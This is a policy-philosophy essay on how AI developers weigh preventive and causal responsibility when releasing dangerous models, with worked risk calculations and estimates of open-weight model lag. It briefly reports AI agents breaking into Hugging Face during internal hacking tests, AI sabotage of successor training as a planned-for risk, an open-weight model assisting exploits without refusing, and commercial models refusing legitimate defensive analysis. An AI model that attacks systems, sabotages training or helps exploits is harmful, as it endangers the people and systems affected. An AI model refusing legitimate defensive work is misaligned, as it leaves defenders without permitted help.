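# Preventive and causal responsibility for shared catastrophic risks from AI

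## The two tests and the decision they are applied to

Some AI developers now plan for the possibility that their own systems will contribute to a disaster. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains how the company, which makes the Claude models, handles catastrophic risk. It covers models that could help a well-funded team build a chemical or biological weapon with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. Other companies are working towards equally capable models, so such a disaster could come from any of them.

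Preventive and causal responsibility are two standards for judging a developer in that position. The preventive standard holds a developer responsible for its effect on the overall chance of a disaster, while the causal standard holds it responsible for the disasters its own systems cause. For a developer with no rivals, the two standards nearly always lead to the same judgment, because the disasters its systems would cause are almost the only ones it could prevent. They lead to different judgments once somebody else could cause the same disaster.

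Suppose a developer has just finished a dangerous model. The model's safeguards are good, but a determined attacker might get past them. Two rivals, which have spent less on safeguards, will finish comparable models within a few months. The developer has to decide whether to let outsiders use its model, and it can ask itself two questions.

The *preventive test* is whether the catastrophe is less probable if the developer releases than if it withholds. Here the answer may well be yes, because customers who would have gone to the careless rivals can now use this developer's safer model instead. The *causal test* is whether the developer's release would be a cause of the catastrophe, whatever others would have done. The answer may also be yes, because an attacker who gets past the safeguards will have used this developer's model, even though the rivals were about to finish their own.

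In 2026, Anthropic changed its commitments because of a preventive argument it makes in its policy. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It says this situation has not yet arisen.

### The terms

A *shared catastrophe* is a disaster that any one of several actors could cause, so its probability depends on what all of them do. Formal models of AI races often assume that the catastrophe is shared. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The danger at any moment depends on how far the more capable firm's capabilities have outpaced safety, so the other firm adds nothing to the danger until it takes the lead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic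 Risk* (2025) has the same structure, but the players are nations. The winner takes nearly everything, while everyone bears the risk.

To *release* a model is to make it available to outsiders, fully or to selected users. To *withhold* it is to keep it from them. Withholding a model does not eliminate the developer's own contribution to the risk, because the developer may still use it for research and a thief may copy its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anthropic plans for both dangers. It expects that, in the near term, sabotage by AI systems will be possible mostly for those used heavily inside AI companies, where they could tamper with the training of their successors. Some policies also mention stopping training or internal use, which goes further than withholding.

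The *baseline* here is what would happen if the developer withheld the model, including what its rivals would do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that the baseline for many AI risks is unclear, because it might or might not include today's AI systems, and if it does, it might include the company's own systems or only those of its competitors. The same paper separates risks that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, from risks that AI creates, such as an AI system going rogue. Even a risk that AI creates has a baseline above zero when two rivals are close behind the developer, because a rival's system could go rogue too.

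A baseline also has to extend into the future. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a model whose weights anyone can download adds little risk if it only provides what is already cheap and easy to get elsewhere. But a comparison on the day of release doesn't show how much harm will follow later, since users can retrain the model and weaken its protections.

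*Absolute risk* is the probability of catastrophe from a developer's own systems, without subtracting what others would do anyway. Anthropic uses the phrase for the risk that remains once its safeguards are in place. *Marginal risk* is the difference a developer's action makes to the total probability of catastrophe, measured against the baseline. For a release:

marginal risk = P(catastrophe if the developer releases) − P(catastrophe if it withholds)

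If this difference is negative, release makes the catastrophe less likely, so the preventive test depends only on the sign of the difference. Safety standards define risk by both the probability and the severity of harm (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). We can leave severity out of the formula here by assuming that the catastrophe is equally bad whoever causes it.

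Marginal risk is measured in percentage points because the same proportional increase does more harm when the starting risk is higher. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A release that raises the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 2% has the same marginal risk, one percentage point, as a release that raises it from 60% to 61%, even though the first doubles the chance and the second barely changes it in proportion.

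Anthropic defines a related phrase, "marginal risk analysis", somewhat differently, as arguing that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower once one considers the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. This definition compares risks between developers rather than measuring the difference between two choices, and the word "unavoidably" implies that the rivals' conduct is settled.

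*Own-cause probability* is the probability, given release, that the catastrophe occurs and this developer's system causes it. The causal test uses a probability because the developer has to decide before anyone knows what will happen, when it can say only that it *may* turn out to be a cause. Own-cause probability differs from absolute risk. A developer's systems can be very dangerous in themselves and yet have a lower own-cause probability if a rival's system is likely to cause the catastrophe first. It also differs from marginal risk, which subtracts the risk that would exist without the release. If a rival would have caused the same catastrophe a week later, the marginal risk of the release may be close to zero while the own-cause probability is unchanged.

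Philosophers have names for the situations that open this gap. In *overdetermination*, two or more causes are present, each enough for the outcome on its own. Two fires reach a house at the same moment, and either would have burned it down. In *preemption*, one cause produces the outcome before a waiting second cause can. The first fire destroys the house and the second arrives to find ashes. In both cases it is true of the fire that did the damage that the house would have burned without it, and yet hardly anyone would say that it did not burn the house. (In the game theory of races, preemption usually means moving early to beat a rival, which is a different idea.)

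*Replaceability* is the degree to which someone else would do the same thing if the agent did not. It comes in degrees because a replacement is rarely exact. A rival's model may arrive three months later or have worse safeguards, and each such difference means the developer's choice has some effect on the total risk.

A *conditional commitment* is a promise to withhold or delay only if stated facts about other developers hold. Anthropic has made one that applies if it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In that case, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead. The promise goes beyond withholding because it covers development as well as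 deployment.

### Duty to prevent and authorship of harm

The two tests correspond to two ordinary meanings of "responsible". The first is having a duty, as a harbour authority is responsible for keeping the channel clear. The second is having caused something, as a drunken pilot is responsible for a collision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* calls the first meaning prospective and the second retrospective. Writers on AI policy usually call the first forward-looking responsibility. *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation* (Hedlund, 2022) describes it as a matter of who should do what to remedy or prevent harm.

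The preventive test expresses the forward-looking sense of responsibility. It assumes that the developer has a duty to make the catastrophe less likely, even if it would start at another organization. This is a substantial assumption, because someone who thinks a company only has to keep its own products safe will see no reason to care about the total risk.

The causal test uses the backward-looking sense of responsibility, although the developer applies it in advance. The developer imagines that the disaster has happened and asks whether its release would be part of the explanation. A yes does not settle whether the developer deserves blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes causal responsibility, such as a faulty gasket's for a breakdown, from a captain's responsibility for a shipwreck. Many other causes contributed to the wreck, but we single out the captain as the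 person who ought to answer for it.

A person can be answerable for a harm without being guilty. A customer who slips and breaks a vase owes the shopkeeper something, but few people would call the customer wicked. Adams (2014), in *No Fault Responsibility For Outcomes*, goes further and holds that people can be responsible for a bad outcome because they took a risk, even if they were right to take it. If Adams is right, a developer whose model passed the preventive test could release it, cause the catastrophe, and be responsible for it without having made a wrong decision.

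For a ship's captain, preventive and causal responsibility fit together. He has a duty to keep the ship safe, and if it sinks, we hold him responsible because he might have saved it by taking that duty more seriously. A shared catastrophic risk is more like several ships in a narrow strait, each able to cause the same collision. The two kinds of responsibility can then conflict. A developer that releases an AI system may do the best it can for everyone's safety and still cause the disaster, while another that withholds its system may avoid causing a disaster but leave the world in more danger than necessary.

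People who disagree about a developer's duty will also disagree about its guilt after a catastrophe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the general point with euthanasia, where observers blame or excuse the same act depending on what they think the person ought to have done. If a careful developer caused a catastrophe, people who thought its job was to lower the total risk would see a reasonable gamble that failed, while people who thought its job was to do no harm would blame it for the harm.

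### The four combinations

A release can lower or raise the total risk, and it may or may not have a chance of causing the harm, which gives four combinations.

| What release does | Example | Preventive test | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the risk and causes nothing | A developer gives hospitals a model that can repair their software but cannot attack anything, before rivals' models can exploit the flaws | Release | No objection |
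| Lowers the risk but may cause the harm | A developer with strong safeguards draws users away from a careless rival, though an attacker may still get past those safeguards | Release | Objection |
| Raises the risk without causing the harm | A developer releases a harmless but impressive model, and a rival skips its safety tests to catch up | Withhold | No objection |
| Raises the risk and may cause the harm | A developer far ahead of everyone publishes the weights of a model that can design new pathogens | Withhold | Objection |

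The tests conflict when release lowers the risk but may cause the harm, and also when it raises the risk without causing the harm. Most of the argument about AI developers concerns the first case, because a company with good safeguards tends to see itself as a careful developer in that position.

The developer that provokes a careless rival gets less attention, and its place in the table is open to dispute. If the rival would have finished testing had the developer not released its system, one could say the release helped cause whatever followed. Own-cause probability excludes this contribution because it counts only what the developer's own system does. The causal test should exclude it too if the rival's free decision to skip testing breaks the causal chain between the release and the harm, but theories of causation differ on whether it does.

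The table also has no row for a release that leaves the total risk unchanged. This would happen if the developer were perfectly replaceable, meaning that a rival would otherwise release the same model with the same safeguards on the same day. The preventive test then gives no reason to release or to withhold. The causal test still counts against release if the developer's model might be the one that does the damage.

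Finally, "may cause the harm" covers both a one-in-a-million chance and a one-in-three chance. Almost any capable model has some chance of causing the harm itself, so a developer that treated every such chance as reason enough not to release a model could release hardly any.

### An example with three developers

One numerical example will serve for both tests. It comes from a reader's comment under a post against the use of marginal risk by David Scott Krueger, who writes the newsletter *The Real AI*. The assumptions are these:

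- There are three developers. Each has an 80% chance of reaching a level of AI that could kill everyone, and these chances are independent of one another.
- The developers that reach this level are equally likely to be the first to do so, and only the first one matters.
- The first system is safe with a probability of 10%. A safe system prevents the catastrophe, including any that a later system would have caused.
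- If the first system is not safe, the catastrophe happens. If no developer reaches the dangerous level, it does not.

The commenter called the example oversimplified, and its percentages are meant to make the arithmetic easy, not to serve as forecasts. The example is also about developing AI rather than releasing a finished model. We can apply it to a release decision by treating release as taking part and withholding as dropping out. If the third developer withholds, the other two remain and their chances don't change. On these figures, the third developer adds less than three percentage points to the total risk, while its own-cause probability is about 30%.

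Several of the assumptions affect how far such a result applies to real companies. Because only the first system matters, any case in which a second developer would have caused the catastrophe if the first had not is one of preemption, and overdetermination never occurs. Assuming that the 80% chances are independent excludes cases in which a developer's departure slows its rivals or its presence speeds them up. It also excludes an agreement among the three to stop.

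A careful developer would dispute the 10% figure. As long as it is the same for everyone, no developer can lower the total risk by taking part, because another participant makes it more likely that someone reaches the dangerous level, without making the first system to do so any safer. A developer that believes it lowers the risk has to claim that its own system is more likely to be safe than its rivals' systems, by enough to outweigh the added chance that someone reaches that level.

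## How the preventive test works

The preventive test compares the probability of catastrophe if the developer releases its model with the probability if it withholds the model. The hard part is deciding what to include in each estimate, and the first thing to settle is what "if" means.

### Why correlations give the wrong answer

Suppose that developers mostly withhold the models that frighten them. A frightening model suggests that the whole field has reached a dangerous stage, so rivals probably have something similar. Across many such decisions, catastrophes would follow withholding more often than release, even if withholding never caused one. Similarly, hospital patients die more often than other people largely because the illnesses that put them in hospital can also kill them.

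The developer therefore has to treat its choice as an intervention. It holds fixed everything that led up to the decision, sets the decision one way and then the other, and works out what would follow from each. Writers on causation mark an intervention with the word "do", which makes the definition of marginal risk more exact:

marginal risk = P(catastrophe | do(release)) − P(catastrophe | do(withhold))

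Philosophers know the distinction from Newcomb's problem. A person may take only a closed box, or both the closed box and a visible sum of money. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if he expected the person to take it alone. People who take only the closed box tend to find the million, because the same disposition explains both their choice and the prediction. The post *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, which discusses a proposal by Meek and Glymour, points out that this correlation disappears if someone intervenes to make the person take only the closed box. The intervention doesn't change the probability that the million is there.

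The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a case closer to that of rival developers. Two players who think exactly alike must each decide, without contact, whether to cooperate. If one cooperates, that is good evidence that the other will too, but it does not cause the other to cooperate. Similarly, a developer that withholds a model may take its own decision as a sign that like-minded rivals will withhold theirs. Under the preventive test, it gets credit only for rivals that hold back *because* it did, for instance because they heard the news and felt less hurried.

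Some decision theorists would count the correlation as well. Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, replies that some participants in the AI race say they will charge ahead whatever anyone else does, so their choices don't even correlate with a careful developer's. This seems right about those participants, but when two cautious developers do reason alike, the choice of decision theory could still change the answer.

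### The parts of the difference

The most obvious effect of a release is the danger from the developer's own system, which outsiders may misuse or which may cause unintended harm. Only the danger that release *adds* counts toward the difference between releasing and withholding. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability. According to Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), OpenAI's investigation found that the main driver was a research model that the company used only internally. That model did harm even though it was withheld from the public, so a developer can't set its own system's danger to zero in the "withhold" estimate.

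A release may also displace a rival that would otherwise have gained the customers and perhaps the lead. This lowers the total risk if the rival is less careful than the developer and raises it if the rival is more careful. Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally relies on this effect.

Displacement works less well against deliberate misuse. Attackers look for the model with the weakest safeguards, so the users who move from a careless rival to a careful developer will mostly be people who never meant any harm. Their move can still help if the rival loses enough revenue to fall behind. But a developer that counts every customer it wins as a reduction in misuse will overestimate how much misuse it has prevented.

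Rivals may also respond to the release by skipping tests to catch up, or by copying good safeguards once customers expect them. For example, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust the safeguards it requires if it can confirm that another developer has released a system with "High" or "Critical" capability, the framework's labels for dangerous levels, without comparable protection. OpenAI must still keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. A careless release could therefore weaken protections at a second company, and the careless developer would have to include that effect in its own marginal risk.

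The model also helps defenders. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, so they could look for flaws in their own software. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that before the public had access to the model, Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, about ten times as many as with the previous model.

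However, attackers can use the same AI system, and they have less to do. Landolt and colleagues model a contest in which the defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while the attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working exploit. The attacker can also study the shipped patch to learn where the flaw was. In their model, when both sides have the same AI system and it improves from the level of GPT-4o to that of Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, and defenders end up barely better off. If only the defender has the new system, the frequency falls to 0.26. The researchers got the success rates behind these figures from a panel of five AI-simulated security experts, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than their exact size. Still, a developer must consider who gets the system first before counting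 its defensive uses as a reduction in risk.

It also matters who could get an equivalent model elsewhere. In Commey's model, what release adds to a group's expected capability at a given date is

added capability = q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to the group, t is the time in years, and λ is the rate at which the group would otherwise find a substitute. One of Commey's cases has attackers who would need five years on average to find a substitute and defenders who would need eight months. After one year, release has added 0.82 units of capability to the attackers and only 0.22 to the defenders. If attackers are the ones with quick access to substitutes, the comparison can go the other way, because withholding then deprives mainly the defenders.

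Finally, a developer may gain influence over safety research and over the rules for everyone. Carlsmith lists things that a leading AI company is well placed to do, such as studying its most capable models and sharing the results, demonstrating alarming model behaviour, and supporting regulation or a pause. He weighs these against the company's part in speeding up the race and in risky development. He is wary of counting good actions that would require a large sacrifice from the company. This caution is sensible, because supporting a pause could require one.

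Part of this influence does not depend on release, because a developer that withholds a model can still study it and publish what it learns. Only the influence it would lose by withholding the model counts toward the difference, and that may be a small share of the influence it gains from being a leading company.

### The example worked through

In the three-developer example, each developer has an 80% chance of reaching the dangerous level, and the first system to get there is unsafe 90% of the time. The chance that none of the three gets there is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. So somebody gets there with a probability of 99.2%, and the risk of catastrophe is

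0.992 × 0.9 = 89.28%

If the third developer withholds, which here means dropping out, the chance that neither of the others gets there is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The risk is then

0.96 × 0.9 = 86.4%

By taking part, the third developer raises the risk of catastrophe by 2.88 percentage points. This marginal risk is small because the two rivals would almost certainly have reached the dangerous level anyway. The third developer changes whether anyone reaches that level in only 3.2% of cases, and 90% of those cases end in catastrophe, which gives the 2.88 points.

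Now let the third developer be more careful, so that its system fails 70% of the time while its rivals' systems still fail 90% of the time. All three are equally likely to be first, so each is first with a probability of 99.2% ÷ 3, or about 33.07%. The two rivals together are first 66.13% of the time. The risk if the careful developer takes part is

(0.3307 × 0.7) + (0.6613 × 0.9) = 23.15% + 59.52% = 82.67%

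That is about 3.7 points below the 86.4% that would remain if it dropped out, so taking part passes the preventive test.

The same result comes from adding up the separate effects. The developer's own system contributes 23.15 points of risk. By taking part it also reduces the rivals' chance of being first from 96% to 66.13%, or by 29.87 points, and 90% of those cases would have ended in catastrophe. Displacement therefore removes 26.88 points:

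23.15 − 26.88 = −3.73 points

The break-even point is the failure rate at which the developer's own contribution is exactly 26.88 points. That rate is 26.88 ÷ 33.07, or about 81.3%. Taking part therefore lowers the risk only if the developer is more than about nine points safer than its rivals.

Racing can undo the gain. Suppose that the careful developer's presence makes its rivals cut corners, so that their failure rate rises from 90% to some higher rate r. The benefit disappears when

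23.15% + (66.13% × r) = 86.4%

which gives r ≈ 95.6%. Above that rate, taking part raises the total risk even though the developer's own system is still much safer than the others. A deterioration of less than six points in the rivals cancels the careful developer's twenty-point advantage, because a rival is still first about two-thirds of the time.

A developer also gets credit under the test if it leads its rivals to behave better. If its own system were no safer than theirs, it would still pass if its influence brought their failure rate below about 85.6%.

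| Developer's failure rate | Rivals' failure rate if it takes part | Total risk if it takes part | Change from 86.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 89.28% | +2.88 points |
| 70% | 90% | 82.67% | −3.73 points |
| 81.3% | 90% | 86.4% | none |
| 70% | 95.6% | 86.4% | none |
| 90% | 85.6% | 86.4% | none |

Racing could also make the rivals more likely to reach the dangerous level, but in this example that alone cannot reverse the result, because they were already very likely to reach it. Even if both were certain to, the risk with the careful developer taking part would be about 84.7%, still below the 86.4% risk without it. The harm from racing comes from making the first system to reach that level less safe.

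The result depends heavily on the rivals being close. If each rival had a 20% chance of reaching the dangerous level instead of 80%, and the careful developer stayed the same, its dropping out would leave a 36% chance that somebody gets there and a risk of 32.4%. If it took part, it would be first about 65% of the time and the risk would rise to about 65.5%. With the same 70% failure rate, it would now add about 33 percentage points of risk, and it would need a failure rate below about 19% to pass the test. A company that believes it is both far ahead and unusually careful can't rely on the argument that somebody else would have done it anyway.

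Nobody knows any of these rates to within a few points. The margins in the example are about eleven points on the developer's own failure rate and under six on its effect on its rivals, so a mistake about either could reverse the answer. The baseline is also hard to measure. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with the alternatives already available.

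### What the test leaves open

Because only the sign of the difference matters, a release that lowered the risk from 86.4% to 86.39% would pass, as would one that lowered it to 10%. The careful developer in the example passes, though the world still faces an 82.7% chance of catastrophe. It might be reasonable to require a minimum reduction, if only to allow for error in the estimates. Anthropic's policy lists what the company must address when it relies partly on marginal risk to justify proceeding despite high industry-wide risk, and the list does not include a minimum reduction. The company must discuss how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

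Relaxing the test to permit small increases in risk creates a related problem, because a developer could divide one large step into ten small ones, each within the limit. The limit therefore needs to apply to the total increase over a set period.

The test also ignores every benefit that does not change the probability of catastrophe. A model that cured several diseases but raised the risk by a hundredth of a point would fail, and a useless model that lowered it by the same amount would pass. Most people would want to weigh the cures too. Commey does this by adding benefits and harms into one sum, with an extra penalty for making model weights public, since nobody can recall them afterwards. The result then depends heavily on how much the benefits count. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, tightly controlled access was the best policy in 31.5% of cases when the advantages of wider access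 had their lowest weights, and in only 6.5% when they had their highest.

However, the same benefit can be counted twice. Carlsmith separates what he calls object-level benefits, such as medicine and economic growth, from benefits that matter mainly because other people might build the same technology. Displacing a careless rival is a benefit of the second kind, and the preventive test already includes it. Much of a company's influence on safety is also of the second kind. Anthropic includes its ability to contribute to safety research and policy among the benefits of continuing. If the company has already used that ability to argue that its marginal risk is low, it cannot also count the ability as a benefit that offsets the remaining risk.

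Carlsmith thinks the direct benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, do not currently justify the danger of building it. In his view, the only viable justification is that someone else might build it anyway. If he is right, the case for taking part rests almost entirely on the preventive comparison, so it depends heavily on what the developer compares taking part with.

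### Options besides releasing and withholding

A developer that compares release only with withholding may overlook a better option. It could give the model to defenders first, sell access through its own servers without publishing the weights, delay release for three months to improve the safeguards, or warn the public and campaign for binding limits on everyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that how a model is made available can substantially affect exposure to risk. Landolt and colleagues complain that company frameworks mostly cover whether to deploy a model and include little about how.

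Their own calculation compares immediate public release, an embargo that keeps the new model from everyone, and a period in which only defenders have it. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the developer's best policy is to give defenders exclusive access for 24 weeks, which would lower the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under immediate public release to 0.27. This assumes that attackers stay one generation behind until the developer gives them access. If a rival releases an equivalent model after eight weeks, defenders lose most of their head start.

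Commey allows for this by giving attackers their own chance of finding a substitute. Early access creates a real head start only if defenders put protection in place before attackers find an equivalent model and before the public release. Let μ be the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and τ the length of the early-access period in years. The probability of a head start is

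μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, a year of early access succeeds only 11% of the time. A longer period would barely help, because the chance of success can never exceed one in nine. Under Commey's main assumptions, defenders need about five months and attackers about a year. The best early-access period is then 1.72 years, and the formula gives defenders about a 72% chance of a head start.

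The same assumptions show how comparing a release with only one alternative can miss a better option. Publishing the weights immediately with safeguards scores −1.112 on Commey's scale of social welfare, and keeping the model behind controlled access scores −1.459. A developer that considered only those two would publish. Giving defenders the model first and publishing later scores −1.067, slightly better than publishing immediately. The inputs are illustrative and the margin is small, so this result doesn't show that early access is better in general. Each of the policies Commey studies is best under some assumptions.

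Campaigning is harder to model, but the three-developer example gives a rough sense of its effect. Suppose the careful developer drops out and campaigns for a binding halt on all developers, with a 5% chance of success. The risk becomes 0.95 × 86.4%, or about 82.1%, slightly below the 82.7% if it takes part. Campaigning breaks even at about a 4.3% chance of success. Such a small chance is enough because a halt would remove the whole risk, whereas the developer's own carefulness removes less than four percentage points.

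A defender of release can answer that a company can campaign without leaving the race. If the careful developer had a 2% chance of winning the halt while taking part, it would need a chance of about 6.2% from outside for dropping out to be the better choice. Leaving could make it more or less persuasive. A leading company has technical credibility and access to officials, which it may lose by leaving. But a company that gives up a profitable business because it thinks the technology could kill everyone gives unusually strong evidence that it is sincere. Carlsmith, who does not think Anthropic should shut down unilaterally now, accepts that a time may come when it should leave the race and devote itself to advocacy or publicly available safety research.

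The same subtraction works for any two options, so none of this refutes the preventive test. But being less risky than complete withholding is a weak result for a release when the developer had better choices. The developer could instead compare its planned release with the feasible alternative it expects to lower the risk most. This standard is much stricter, because the careful developer in the example, who lowers the risk by 3.7 points, would still fail if an option it had rejected would have lowered the risk by four.

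## Estimating what would happen if a model were withheld

A developer that releases a model never finds out what would have happened if it had withheld the model. It has to estimate that half of the preventive test in advance, and most of what it needs to know is about rivals, thieves, attackers and defenders.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a procedure for making such estimates about open models, whose weights anyone can download. The analyst names a specific threat, such as fraudulent emails tailored to one victim, and assesses how serious it already is without open models and how well existing defences cope. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, assesses how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions behind the answer. The researchers found that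 earlier studies of misuse disagreed partly because they had covered different parts of this procedure.

The procedure compares an open model with closed models and older technology. A developer deciding on a release also has to ask how long the comparison will hold, because new alternatives may appear within six months.

### Who could get the capability anyway

Some attackers may already have the capability. If a hostile state has an adequate substitute for the model, as in one of Commey's cases, withholding the model can be justified only if the casual misuse and lasting harm this prevents outweigh what defenders lose.

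Attackers without a substitute may steal the weights, train a copy on the model's answers (known as distillation), buy access through an intermediary, or wait for somebody else's model. Commey gives each route a rate and adds the rates together. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group would need four years on average to steal the model, two years to distil it and one year to get a comparable open-weight model. The rates are 0.25, 0.5 and 1 per year. They add up to 1.75, so the average wait is about seven months. The chance that the group has a substitute within six months is

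1 − e^(−1.75 × 0.5) ≈ 58%

A developer that considered only open-weight models would put the chance at 39%.

This calculation assumes that the routes are independent. Commey also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, which is doubtful when the substitute is an open-weight model, because both groups can download it on the same day. If most substitutes are open-weight models, attackers and defenders will differ more in how quickly they can use the capability than in when they get it.

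### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models matter especially for the baseline because users can remove their safeguards and nobody can cut off access. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in May that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better on an index that combines many benchmarks.

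This criterion is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. If the open-weight model must score strictly higher, the average lag grows to six months. Epoch AI also gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models.

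A general index may not track the capability that matters for a particular catastrophe. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag specifically for hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack on its own, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks and they contain no active defenders.

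Later estimates range from about three to seven months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind.

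The choice of benchmark can greatly change the estimate. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at finding known vulnerabilities. Barry put the same model half a year behind. Another difficulty, according to the AI newsletter Interconnects, is that evaluators often use simple test set-ups instead of the coding software that developers train their models to work with.

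A model can also be dangerous while well behind the best models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, and found it better than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leaders. The Decoder reported that it nevertheless helped with exploits and attacks without refusing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per exploit. The developer therefore needs to estimate when a substitute will be good enough to do the harm in question, which may be long before it matches the best model.

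The lags were also measured while developers were releasing their leading models. Outsiders can't distil a model they can't query, so withholding may lengthen the lag. An average lag is also a poor predictor of how long rivals will take to match a model that jumps ahead. Epoch AI found Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on its hacking index. AISI counts both that model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in the same month, among the largest jumps it has seen, which suggests that one closed rival was much closer than the seven months a developer might have inferred from the trend.

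### Who gains access only through the release

The lag depends on the user's hardware. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, recommends at least 64 AI chips to run its Kimi K3 model. Tom's Hardware reports that the best open-weight model that fits on one server scores ten points below the leader on a general index, and the best one for a single chip 23 points below. A government can run the largest models itself, but someone with one chip has to use a weaker model or rent a stronger one from a hosting company, which might notice an attack.

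People who can't get a capability elsewhere gain the most from a release. Commey separates sophisticated attackers, who will pursue substitutes, from opportunistic ones, who use whatever is easy to get. Opportunistic attackers would rarely find a substitute, so a release gives them nearly the full capability. Safeguards that an expert could remove can still stop many of them. In his main case, Commey assumes that safeguards on an open-weight model deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce defenders' benefit by 13%.

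Some defenders also depend on a model's release. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 attack on its systems, it first tried commercial models, which refused requests containing real attack code. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to finish the analysis, which covered more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions. A baseline that assumed every defender could use a commercial service would have been wrong in this case.

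The developer must also consider whether it could reverse the release. If it withholds a model, it can still release it later, but it can't recall weights once it has published them. AISI notes that publication permanently removes the developer's ability to monitor users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model. If the developer instead sells access through its own servers, it can switch the model off, but that won't undo any harm already done.

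Reversibility can change the sign of the marginal risk. Suppose a developer thinks its model will probably lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, but sees a 10% chance that the model is much more dangerous than it appears. If it is, publishing the weights raises the risk by 20 points, while hosted access raises it by only two, because the developer can shut the model down. The expected changes are

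publishing the weights: (0.9 × −1) + (0.1 × 20) = +1.1 points

hosted access: (0.9 × −1) + (0.1 × 2) = −0.7 points

Hosted access passes the preventive test, but publishing the same model's weights fails it, even though the developer expects the model to be safe.

### What a few months are worth

If open-weight models will catch up anyway, withholding a model mainly delays access to its capabilities. AISI calls the time they take to catch up a "preparation time" for defenders. Whether it is long enough depends on how fast defenders work.

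Landolt and colleagues provide figures for a rough calculation. Their model runs in weekly rounds, and each side has some chance of completing its next step in each round. With Mythos Preview, the chance of finding a flaw is 31%, that of building an exploit is 26%, that of writing a patch is 31% and that of testing it is 37%. A step with a 31% chance per week takes 1 ÷ 0.31, or about 3.2 weeks on average. An attacker with the model therefore needs about 7.1 weeks to find a flaw and build an exploit. A defender needs about 10.2 weeks to find the flaw, write and test a patch, and ship it, which takes one more week. Doing the same sums with the rates for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, gives the average times under three policies:

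| Policy | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the new model | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Nobody gets it | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Only defenders get it | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

The patch comes first only if defenders alone have the new model. Users take about nine more weeks to install the patch after it ships, so protecting everyone against a single flaw takes about 19 weeks, or 4.4 months. Defenders narrowly miss the deadline if an equivalent open-weight model arrives after four months, but have roughly two months to spare if it arrives after six or seven. This calculation is optimistic, because defenders have many flaws to fix and attackers can learn from the patches.

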